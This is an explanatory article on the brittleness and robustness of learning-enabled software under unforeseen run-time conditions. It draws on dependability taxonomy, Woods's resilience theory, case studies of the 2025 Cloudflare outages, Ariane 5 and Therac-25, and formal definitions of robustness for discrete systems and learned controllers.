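# Brittleness and robustness of learning-enabled software under unforeseen conditions at run time

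## What do brittleness, robustness and unforeseen conditions mean?

Learning-enabled software has at least one part that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include the vision system of a driverless car and an assistant that runs on a language model. Developers build and test such software under assumptions about its inputs, its surroundings and the other programs it relies on. Some of these assumptions turn out to be wrong once the software is in use. Brittle software works well up to some limit and then collapses. Robust software keeps doing its job across some range of departures from what the developers assumed. An unforeseen condition is a departure that they neither specified nor tested for.

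The vocabulary comes from several fields, including dependable computing, control engineering, machine learning and the study of how hospitals and space missions cope with surprise. The same word often means different things in different fields.

### Faults, errors and failures

A hospital program might keep a running average of each patient's temperature and, at six every evening, alert a doctor if the average is above 38 °C. Nurses usually take four readings a day, so the programmer had the code add up the day's readings and divide by four. That line of code is a fault. Every morning it stores a wrong average, such as 9.25 °C after a first reading of 37 °C. The wrong average is an error, but nobody uses it before evening, and by then the fourth reading has corrected it. On a busy day, nurses take only three readings, all of 39 °C. The program divides their sum by four, gets 29.25 °C and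 sends no alert, which is a failure.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause is a matter of judgment here, since someone could blame either the division by four or the nurse who skipped a reading. The taxonomy counts both as faults. The skipped reading is an external fault, and the division by four is a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. If the specification had called for division by four, the missing alert would still be a failure, and the fault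 would be in the specification.

One program's failure can cause another to fail. If a second program uses the alerts to assign beds, the missing alert is an external fault for that program and may make it fail too. The failure on the ward is also hard to spot, because a doctor who gets no alert sees just what she would see for a healthy patient. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure and keep "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering anything. But with learned software, "silent failure" usually means a wrong output that looks normal.

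### Components that learn and systems that adapt

Anyone who reads the ward program can find the division by four and correct it. A learning-enabled component offers no such line. Its developers choose a mathematical function f with a large number of adjustable parameters θ, collect n examples that pair an input x with a desired output y, and pick a loss ℓ, which scores how far an output lies from the desired one. A computer then searches for parameters that make the average loss over the examples small:

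(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The examples and the score take the place of a line-by-line specification. They put no direct constraint on what f returns for an input unlike any of the xᵢ. (When the inputs met in use differ statistically from the training examples, engineers speak of distribution shift.)

Langford's *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives a small example. Langford tested an image classifier that labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly by adding artificial raindrops to the pictures, as if water had landed on the lens. Some drops made no difference, but others of a different size or in a different place turned a correct label into a wrong one, and nobody could predict which ones would. In the terms above, the raindrop is an external fault and the classifier's sensitivity to it is the vulnerability. That vulnerability lies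 in the combined effect of all the parameters, so a programmer can't edit it directly.

Adapting is a separate property from learning. A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design, which puts a feedback loop around an ordinary system. In a video-streaming service, for instance, the loop would monitor response times and analyse whether delays exceed a target. If they do, it would plan a change, such as adding ten servers or lowering the picture quality, then execute it and repeat the cycle. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as a model of how many viewers one server can handle. Researchers call this a MAPE-K loop, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Langford's test rover combines learning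 with adapting by using a loop of this kind around a learned object detector that works from a camera.

The loop can only use what its designers gave it. The streaming service can respond to delay because someone provided a measurement of delay and a command that starts servers. If every film came out green, no step of the loop would react. Even so, when Hezavehi and colleagues surveyed 51 researchers in the field, over 70% thought engineers could build self-adaptive systems that cope with changes nobody anticipated, though the survey collected opinions and did not test any systems. The researchers also do not fully agree on what uncertainty means. When an earlier round of the survey asked 53 of them to define it, 25 described a lack of knowledge about the system or its environment, 11 described unpredictable situations at run time, and the rest gave various other answers.

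### Robust against what?

The usual engineering definition of robustness comes from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, and has been in use since at least 1990. By this definition, a system or component is robust to the extent that it still works properly when it receives "invalid inputs" or has to run under "stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, analyses this definition for an audience of lawyers. He first points out that it makes robustness a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask whether a program is robust rather than how robust it is.

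The term "invalid" is a problem because it depends on which inputs the developers choose to accept. Ladkin imagines a database of body temperatures whose developers accept any value from 35 to 38 °C. A reading of 34 is then invalid, but it would be valid if they had chosen 33 to 40. The range is an assumption about patients, and it can be a poor one. The narrower range, for example, would reject a reading of 39 °C from a patient with a fever. An input can also be valid but wrong, as when a nurse measures 38 and types 36.

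Ladkin points out that mature techniques exist for writing software that provably never halts on a run-time error, and that such software is perfectly robust in the standard's sense. The ward program could be robust in this sense and still miss the fever, since all three of its readings were valid. A photograph with a raindrop on it is also a valid image, because it has the right format and number of pixels.

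Ladkin sets aside the other half of the definition, "stressful environmental conditions", because heat and damp can ruin a computer but cannot change the sum of 2 and 3. This seems right for hand-written code, but less so for learned components that use a camera or microphone, because rain and glare reach the software as valid input. Many failures of such components fall under the clause he sets aside.

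SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, lists the IEEE wording alongside two other definitions, one about withstanding "external demands" and one about "adverse conditions", but neither states which demands or conditions count. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which leaves the list of faults to whoever writes the specification. Control engineers use a stricter definition. According to *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex* (2018), robustness in their field concerns how sensitive a system's performance is to a well-defined set of disturbances. A claim of robustness is complete only when it specifies both the set of disturbances and the property that should hold despite them, as later formal definitions do.

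Loose use of the word "robust" can do damage. In *Bates v Post Office*, an English civil case about the accounting system Horizon, counsel for the Post Office called the system robust, meaning that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that controls limited the harm in the rest. Ladkin observes that this has more to do with reliability than with robustness in the engineering sense, and that supporting the claim would require failure rates for the system and for each control, along with evidence that they do not all fail together. Prosecutors had accused people who ran local post offices of fraud based on Horizon's records, and courts had convicted some of them. The 2019 judgment found that Horizon could complete transactions incorrectly and show transactions that had never taken place.

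### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

If robustness always refers to a specified set of disturbances, describing what happens outside that set requires another word. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people and machines handle surprises, describes brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. The opposite is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond those boundaries when a surprise occurs.

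He assumes that resources are finite and that change continues. With finite resources, every system can handle only a limited range of situations, called its envelope, and continuing change sooner or later produces events outside it. Better design can move the edge of the envelope but cannot remove it. However robust a system is, one therefore cannot tell from its robustness what it will do at the edge.

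In Woods's account, a system there loses its capacity to manoeuvre, meaning its remaining room to respond. A hospital emergency department on an ordinary night has spare beds and staff. As patients arrive it uses them up, and when none remain it has reached saturation, the point at which it can no longer keep pace with demand. A brittle department collapses at that point. One with graceful extensibility anticipates the shortage and adapts by calling in people from elsewhere and putting some tasks ahead of others, as emergency rooms do after a mass-casualty event. Woods therefore offers a second, more practical definition of brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

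The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* applies the distinction to power grids. Composite poles that survive a storm make a grid more robust, while backup generators make it more extensible. The distinction is not sharp, however. A pole protects against one sort of event and a generator helps whatever the cause of the outage, but the generator also has to be bought beforehand, and the grid reaches a new limit when the fuel runs out. Woods would probably not object to this, since Woods (2018) insists in *Resilience is a Verb* that the ability to stretch has to be in place before the surprise comes.

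In the same essay, Woods makes the stronger claim that tuning a system for the conditions its designers expect makes it more fragile under conditions they don't expect. He relies on work by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found such a trade-off in highly optimised systems. Woods says that as systems become larger and more interdependent, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a bigger share of their failures.

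Woods argues that people keep failures from happening more often. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when a system meets trouble that nobody designed it for, its operators change it until it works again. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods applies this to autonomous machines, warning that systems as designed are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because human improvisation hides the shortfall. A developer who replaces the operators with automation may also remove the system's extensibility. The evidence comes mostly from case studies of hospitals, military organisations, space missions and web companies, which make the pattern believable but do not show how often a given system will reach its limits.

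Researchers on learning-enabled systems distinguish robustness from resilience differently. For Langford, a robust system is less sensitive to noise in its environment, and a resilient one adapts itself to adverse conditions to limit failure. Woods would call much of this resilience robustness, because Langford identifies the adverse conditions, such as raindrops, in advance and simulates them to prepare the system. Ecologists have the same difficulty with the terms. Levin (2018) notes in *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* that some traditions say "resilience" and others "robustness" for the same property.

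### Four kinds of unforeseen condition

An event is unforeseen if it falls outside the designers' picture of the world, however often it occurs. Woods calls such events "model surprises". A once-in-a-century flood is not a surprise to a town that has planned for it. But a program designed for four readings can fail on an ordinary day when a hospital ward takes only three. We can distinguish four kinds of model surprise.

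The simplest unforeseen condition is a new kind of input. For example, a supermarket till that identifies fruit by camera may have to label a fruit that the shop began to stock last week.

Familiar inputs can also occur in a new combination. A railway's website may have sold thousands of child fares and thousands of return tickets, and run through several autumn clock changes, without ever having sold a child's return ticket during the hour that occurs twice. Twenty such yes-or-no circumstances give more than a million combinations. Avižienis and colleagues hold that intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests trigger most of the faults left in large, complex software, which makes these faults rare and very hard to reproduce.

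An unforeseen condition can also be a familiar event at a new scale. A concert ticket site has handled many purchases before, but when a sale opens, half a million people may try to buy at once. Load above a certain level can disrupt the timing between parts of a program that work correctly at any lower load. The emergency department faces a similar problem on a mass-casualty night.

Finally, something the software depends on may change. Suppose a gardening app warns of frost when a weather service reports a temperature below zero, and the service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It now reports a freezing night as 30, and the app sends no warning. The weather service works as its new documentation describes, so it has not failed. Software that calls a language model over the internet runs the same risk whenever the vendor replaces the model.

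Real events often mix these kinds. During a snowstorm, a car's camera records new kinds of images, and far more people than usual use the app for hiring the car.

Deliberate attacks, which Avižienis and colleagues define as malicious external faults, need separate treatment because they don't occur at random. Raindrops land on a lens at random, so an engineer can ask how often one will land in a bad place. An attacker can find the spot where a smear does the most damage and put one there every time, and records of ordinary rainy days can't be used to estimate how often that will happen. An attack and an accident may still expose the same weakness. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to a burst of physical interference that gets in where shielding is missing.

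## How does one broken assumption bring down software with a learned component?

On 18 November 2025, visitors to X, OpenAI and many other websites got an error page. The sites' own servers were working, but the sites all used Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, stores copies of pages close to users and filters out attacks. Cloudflare's engineers had caused the outage by changing the permissions on a database, though they first suspected an attack on the network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, explains how the change led to the outage.

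### From a permission change to a crash

Every request to a customer's site passes through a Cloudflare program called the core proxy, which runs the request through a series of modules. The Bot Management module contains the learned component, a model that scores each request to separate human visitors from automated programs, or bots. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model read its list of about 60 features, each a single trait of a request, from a feature file. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

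A database query produced the list by retrieving the names and types of all the columns in one table. Cloudflare spreads this table's data over many machines. Users see one combined table in a database called "default", and the pieces are stored in a second database called "r0". Until that morning, an account that requested column names got only the ones in "default". The query depended on this because it did not specify a database.

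At 11:05 UTC, engineers made the accounts' access to "r0" explicit. They had a good reason, since finer permissions would stop one user's bad query from affecting others. But the same query now returned the columns in "r0" as well, and the feature file filled up with duplicates. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled. (If about 60 features were in use and the bad file held over 200, it more than tripled.)

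The module reserved memory for its features in advance to save time, so it had a fixed limit of 200 features. The new version of the proxy checked this limit and returned an error when the file exceeded it, but the code that received the error did not handle it. That code is written in the programming language Rust, where a function that may fail returns either a value or an error. The programmer had called "unwrap", which takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the running thread. The proxy then answered requests that depended on the module with a server error, and customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28.

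Something the software depended on had changed. The database now gave a more complete answer than before, but neither it nor the model was at fault. The learned component still contributed indirectly, because a bot detector goes out of date without a steady supply of new data. To provide that data, Cloudflare had built a fast route from one database query to every machine it ran. The company's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that new software went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, with checks at each stage. Configuration data, including the feature file, skipped these stages.

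### Why engineers suspected an attack

The permission change reached the database cluster gradually. The query ran every five minutes on some part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the change. With half the cluster updated, about half the files would be bad. A good file brought the network back, and the next bad one took it down again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco, describes how, from outside, the same test of the same site could succeed, fail five minutes later and then succeed again. Once the whole cluster had the change, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

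Software faults don't usually clear up on their own every few minutes, but attacks often come in waves, and Cloudflare had recently faced some very large attacks. Then its public status page, which Cloudflare hosts outside its own network so that it will survive an outage, also went down. This was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that someone was attacking both the network and the status page.

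The first symptoms also appeared away from the fault, in Workers KV, a storage service that relies on the proxy. Engineers spent the first part of the outage trying to relieve that service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they had an older, correct file in place worldwide. The last services recovered at 17:06.

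Cloudflare's reliance on its own products made the repair slower. Its security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. Customers often couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. Cloudflare's debugging tools add information to every unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this used up processor time and slowed the traffic that still got through. After the good file went out, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of another hour, a small case of what Woods calls saturation.

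### Loud and silent failure

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, so the same bad file reached two different programs. The new proxy crashed. The old one kept running and reported no errors, but it could not compute bot scores properly and gave every request a score of zero. Sites with rules against bots therefore treated every visitor as a bot and turned real people away. Sites on the old proxy that did not use the scores were unaffected.

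A crash or error message revealed the new proxy's failure, but the old proxy failed silently because its wrong output had the same form as a correct one.

An obvious failure can do far more harm than losing the function that broke. Cloudflare's module supplied a score, and the proxy could have let visitors through without it, but instead the sites became unreachable. However, Cloudflare and its customers knew within minutes that something was wrong. ThousandEyes saw organisations begin to route their traffic around Cloudflare at about 11:48, when the company acknowledged the problem. This made their sites reachable, but without Cloudflare's bot filtering or nearby copies of their pages. For X, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, while in Seattle it only doubled, from 4.1 to 8.3. Software that controls a machine may have no such alternative, and stopping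 can itself cause trouble, as it did when Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025.

The silent failure did less harm that day. At 13:05, engineers moved Workers KV and Access, a login service, back to an older version of the proxy, which they knew had the same problem but with smaller effects.

But a silent failure can last much longer. If every customer had been on the old proxy, no wave of server errors would have prompted an investigation. The owner of a shop that was turning customers away would have seen only that business was slow. The failure was also easier to notice because zero meant "bot", and people who can't get into a site may complain. If the old proxy had given everyone a high score, bots would have entered freely and no visitor would have had a reason to report anything.

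Which of the two proxies was more robust depended on the disturbance. On 5 December 2025, a second outage hit about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes, and this time the old proxy failed and the new one did not. Engineers had used a kill switch, a control for quickly turning off a faulty rule, to disable an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had used the switch many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, but a later line of code looked for the results of the skipped rules, found none and stopped with an error. That mistake had been in the old proxy for years.

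### The repairs

Prince listed four repairs on the day of the first outage. The company added others in December, after the second, and Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. Each main repair removes an assumption that had failed.

| Repair | Assumption it removes |
| --- | --- |
| Check files from Cloudflare's own systems as strictly as files from users | Files made in-house are always well formed |
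| Release configuration changes in stages, watch the effects and reverse bad changes automatically | New data is safe to send everywhere at once |
| Keep the last good file if the new one is unreadable | A usable new file will always arrive |
| Let traffic through if a module such as Bot Management fails | Every module always returns an answer |
| Forbid "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts | An error at this point cannot happen |
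| Add switches that turn off a feature across the network | Engineers can repair a feature fast enough without turning it off |
| Limit the resources that error reports may use | Errors are rare |
| Give engineers backup access to 18 key services | Cloudflare's products will be working when engineers need them for a repair |

Filtering the original query by database name would also have prevented the November outage, but few other failures. The repairs in the table cover a wider range. Cloudflare expects that the staged release would now catch the same bad file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic.

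Some of the repairs have drawbacks. Letting traffic through without a score, which engineers call failing open, replaces an obvious failure with one that visitors and site owners may not notice, and it lets bots through too. Cloudflare's design partly addresses this by logging the error for engineers. That seems better than what either proxy did in November, provided that someone reads the log. An old feature file also becomes less useful as bots change, and a staged release delays the response to a new attack. The company accepts this delay because it considers near-instant changes "rarely necessary".

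The extra switches are a mixed case, since a kill switch set off the December outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends them, arguing that systems will always behave in ways nobody expected and that operators can respond better if they have more ways to change a system while it runs.

### The same pattern in conventional software

Software without any learned parts can fail in much the same way. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. A unit that measured the rocket's motion tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large because it depended on horizontal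 velocity, which increased much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could never get so large, and nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight path. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error. Its backup had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software on the same data. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data rather than as a sign of failure and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The calculation that triggered the error served no purpose after lift-off. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, the corrective measures included switching off that calculation at lift-off and no longer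 shutting down the processor when it detected a fault.

We can't judge how common the pattern is from two famous cases. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, looked for it in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They searched the projects' bug databases for high-priority reports from 2010 onwards. To exclude bugs that developers had found in their own testing, they dropped reports where the same person had reported the problem and taken on the repair. They then chose 198 failures at random from the rest. Two people examined each failure separately, using the logs, the source code and the developers' discussions, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

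Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 92% of these, compared with 25% of the other failures, the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly. Some of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the whole system in response to a much wider class of errors than the programmer intended. In 2%, it was unfinished and contained a note to complete it later, and one such case took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In a further 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the problem.

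The remaining 34% were harder. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking them and marked good data as permanently lost.

Cloudflare's "unwrap" fits the simpler cases well. The proxy checked for files with too many features, so someone had foreseen the problem, but nobody had written a sensible response. Yuan and colleagues found that developers had checked for the error in all but one of the catastrophic cases of this type. Monperrus (2015) argues in *Software that Learns from its Own Failures* that hand-written recovery code has a fundamental limit because developers cannot foresee every failure. That limit surely exists, but it explains only about a third of the catastrophic failures in Yuan's sample. Most of the others came from errors that developers had thought of and then neglected.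 For example, one programmer had written "Will never happen" next to an error that could occur when a number overflowed.

The 92% figure does not measure how often error handling fails, because errors that software handles correctly seldom lead to a bug report. Yuan and colleagues say that many of the bugs behind the figure were visible in the error handler itself. This is their reply to the objection that nearly every bug might count as bad error handling, since a handler can lead to almost any other part of a program. To support their claim, they built a simple checking tool, Aspirator, which would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. It also found 121 new bugs in nine systems, and five empty error handlers in its own code.

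The study is much less informative about silent failures. Its sample includes 74 unexpected shutdowns, 17 of them catastrophic, and 44 incorrect results, only one of them catastrophic. These counts do not show that wrong results are mostly harmless. Users can report only what they notice, and a wrong answer would rarely meet the study's definition of a catastrophe because it does not usually stop them from using the system.

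The systems had also undergone extensive testing, including deliberate fault injection. 77% of the failures took more than one event to trigger, and in most of those the events had to come in a particular order. But three events or fewer were enough in 90% of cases, and almost all the failures would occur on a cluster of three machines, so someone who knew what to look for could have reproduced most of them with little effort.

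### Random changes that leave tests passing

All these cases make software look fragile, but there is experimental evidence on the other side. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, took 22 programs and made random changes to their code. Each change copied, deleted or swapped a statement or a machine-level instruction, in a part of the program that its tests actually ran. They then measured

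mutational robustness = (changed versions that compile and pass every test) / (all changed versions)

The average was 36.8%, and the lowest for any program was 21.2%. Schulte and colleagues conclude that the common view of software as brittle to small disturbances is wrong.

Poor tests can't fully explain the robustness, though some of the tests were poor. Robustness averaged 43.7% for ordinary working programs, whose tests often ran less than half the code. It was still 29.8% for a set of programs with very thorough tests, and 26.7% for simple sorting programs whose tests ran every line. The researchers inspected 35 changed versions of one sorting program, bubble sort, that had passed the tests, and all of them still sorted correctly. Many did some unnecessary work or printed different spacing. There are many correct ways to write a program, and a random edit quite often produces another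 one.

This finding about code is real, but Schulte and colleagues changed the program and kept the inputs the same, whereas at Cloudflare and on Ariane 5 an unchanged program received different inputs. Biologists similarly distinguish an organism's robustness to mutations from its robustness to a new environment. The two often have the same causes in living things, but whether they do in software is an open question. Schulte and colleagues say that their work does not address robustness while a program is running.

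Passing the old tests is also weak evidence of how software will handle new inputs. Suppose a random edit had deleted the proxy's check on the number of features. With a file of 60 features, the edited proxy would behave like the original and pass the same tests. The two could differ only on a file with more than 200 features.

Another experiment shows this in practice. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back a test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 changed versions of each program, all of which passed the original tests. For eight of the programs, at least one version also passed a held-back test that the unedited program failed. In these cases, the edit happened to remove the effect of a bug. But two programs can pass all the same tests and still behave differently on the next input, and the difference may not be an improvement.

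The share of changed programs that pass also depends on what the tests check. Only about 27% of the randomly changed versions of bubble sort passed tests that compared the output with the right answer. When Schulte and colleagues replaced those tests with one that only required the program to run without crashing, 84.8% passed. More than half of the random changes therefore produced a program that ran to the end but sorted the numbers wrongly.

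## How can robustness be defined precisely?

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, offers a way to write down both parts of a robustness claim, the disturbances and the property that should survive them. A typical proof about a program establishes the statement

C‖E ⊨ P

where C is the software, E is a model of its environment and P is the property it must keep. The double bar means that C and E run together, and the symbol ⊨ means that P holds whatever the two of them do. E might describe a nurse at a keyboard or a network that carries messages.

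The proof covers only E. If a real nurse presses keys in an order that E does not allow, P may or may not hold. A precise definition of robustness has to identify the environments beyond E in which P still holds.

### Robustness as a set of tolerated deviations

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment E as a finite list of states, a finite list of actions and a set of transitions. A transition such as (idle, start, busy) means that the action "start" can move a machine from idle to busy. P must be a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. To check P, a computer explores everything that C and E can do together and looks for a path to an error.

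A deviation d is a set of transitions that the environment E lacks. Adding them to E produces a new environment, E_d. The software C tolerates d if it satisfies the property P in E_d, written C‖E_d ⊨ P. Only additions matter, because removing a transition can't create a new path to an error.

Robustness, written Δ, is the set of tolerated deviations that are not contained in any larger tolerated deviation. Δ leaves out the smaller ones because software that tolerates a set of extra transitions also tolerates any part of that set. Δ often has several members, because two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a lift might be safe with either a sticking door sensor or a slow brake, but not with both. Engineers can add a constraint that rules out impossible environments, and each choice of C, E, P and constraint gives exactly one Δ.

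Checking every possible deviation one by one is impractical. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small factory cell with 6 states and 3 actions. It has 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible transitions, of which the normal model contains 7. The other 101 can form 2¹⁰¹ different deviations, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Meira-Góes and colleagues avoid checking each one by adding all the missing transitions at once, then finding which to remove so that the system never reaches an error. Different ways of removing them lead to the different members of Δ. The worst case still grows exponentially, but their tool finished each of its case studies in under five seconds.

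### How Δ exposes the Therac-25 bug

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. It could fire an electron beam or a much more dangerous X-ray beam. Before it fired an X-ray, a turntable had to rotate a part called the flattener into place.

In the model that Meira-Góes and colleagues built, C consists of the computer terminal, the beam and the turntable. E is the nurse's expected workflow. She types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. P is the formula

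G(XFIRED → FLATMODE)

which means that at all times (G), if an X-ray has just fired, the flattener is in place.

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that kept the beam out of X-ray mode until the flattener was in place. The Therac-25 lacked them because they seemed too expensive. Both machines satisfy P as long as the nurse follows the workflow, so ordinary verification does not distinguish between them.

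Their Δs do differ. With the constraint that the nurse fires the beam at most once, the Therac-20 tolerates everything the Therac-25 does and more. Both tolerate a nurse who presses enter repeatedly, but only the Therac-20 tolerates one who types "e" by mistake, presses the up arrow to go back and types "x" instead. On the Therac-25, the flattener then needs time to rotate into place, and a nurse who presses enter and "b" quickly enough fires an X-ray without it. No member of the Therac-25's Δ allows this key sequence, and the same bug caused the real overdoses.

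The researchers then repaired the model in software by making the terminal ignore all keypresses between the "beam ready" message and the moment the turntable stops in the right place. The largest deviation in Δ grew from 21 transitions to 26, and the repaired machine became exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

This example reconstructs a famous bug, and the people who built the model knew where the bug was. Their model includes the up arrow and the turntable's delay. To find the bug, the machine's original engineers would have had to include both, but they would not have had to think of the fatal key sequence, because the comparison finds it.

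Δ is also useful when there is only one design. Meira-Góes and colleagues analysed a pump that gives patients pain medicine and must not give any after a power failure. The pump passes verification because a nurse who follows the workflow never unplugs it during treatment. Its Δ includes some changes to the order of the nurse's programming steps, but no deviation in which someone unplugs the pump unexpectedly.

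Another case compares two properties of the same voting machine design. A voter leaves the booth without confirming her vote, and a corrupt official goes in and changes it, as happened in a real American election fraud. The first property forbids the official to select, vote for or confirm a candidate, while the second forbids only confirming. The machine is equally robust for both, even though the second property is weaker, because anyone who can reach the confirmation step can also go back and select and vote for another candidate. Asking for the voter's password again at confirmation would make the machine more robust for the second property than for the first. Such comparisons are useful to designers who want a system to keep its most important goal when it has to give up others.

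### Which deviations can really happen?

Most mathematically possible transitions are physically impossible, such as a machine delivering a part before any part has gone in. An expert has to do a lot of work to write a constraint that excludes them all. Shih and colleagues therefore gave descriptions of three systems to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for every deviation that a realistic fault could cause. A conventional program then checked which combinations of the proposed transitions each system tolerated.

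For a simplified Therac-25 with 64 conceivable transitions, GPT-5.2 proposed 9, and the researchers judged 6 of them physically possible. These were enough to rediscover the main result, that the machine tolerated an operator repeatedly pressing enter but not mistakenly choosing electrons.

The lists were much less complete for a communication protocol with 2,048 conceivable transitions. GPT-5.2 proposed 16, of which 10 were possible. Claude proposed 168, of which 60 were possible. Only 5 of those 60 were also on GPT-5.2's list, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 realistic deviations. The check is exact, but it covers only the proposed transitions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any that the list omits. Longer lists can also take longer to check. For two of Claude's three lists, the checking program had not finished after 24 hours.

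### Learned classifiers and controllers

Δ requires a finite list of states, which nobody can write for a neural network that takes camera images or speeds as input. Researchers who study image classifiers often use a simpler property, that small changes to a picture should not change its label. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) measures this as the probability that a random change to a picture leaves the classifier's label unchanged. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" gets a perfect score. A robustness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which property it measures.

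Together, the two quantities give a lower bound on accuracy on altered inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 91% of ordinary pictures, and a given amount of blur changes the label it gives to 5% of them but never changes what they show. Tibo and colleagues prove that its accuracy on the blurred pictures is then at least 91% − 5% = 86%.

Kang (2021) argues in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* that this focus on the classifier is too narrow, because what matters is whether the whole system still does its job. Pixels change because of events in the environment, such as snow falling or somebody knocking the camera, so engineers have to start with the environment to know which changes to test.

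Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, do this for learned controllers. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good results. In their CarRun example, a simulated car has to drive between two boundary lines without crossing them and without going too fast. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for demands on quantities that vary over time:

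□(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂)

Here y is the car's sideways position, v is its speed, and C₁ and C₂ are the limits. The box means "at all times" and the wedge means "and".

The logic also assigns each run a number, called its robustness value, which measures by how much the run met or broke the requirement. If the requirement is s − 3 > 0 and the signal s is 5, the value is 5 − 3 = 2. If s is 1, the value is −2 and the run has broken the requirement. For two demands joined by "and", the value is the smaller of the two, and for "at all times" it is the smallest value during the run. A car that came within 0.4 of the position limit and 0.1 of the speed limit, but no closer to either, would score 0.1. Because this calculation compares a distance with a speed, the size of the result depends on the units, but its sign does not.

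A robustness value describes one run under one set of conditions. To describe how much change a controller can tolerate, Zhang and colleagues let some of the simulator's parameters vary. CarRun has two such parameters, normally 20 and 0.5, which set how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. The controller tolerates a pair of values if every possible run with them has a robustness value of at least zero. Its tolerance is the largest set of parameter values it tolerates.

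Nobody can compute that set exactly for a neural network in a simulator with random events, because there are too many runs to check and the set can have any shape. The researchers instead look for the smallest change in the parameters that makes the controller violate its requirement. They argue that small changes are more likely in practice and that designers should deal with them first. Their argument seems right for worn parts and badly calibrated steering, but less so for ice, which can remove most of a road's grip overnight.

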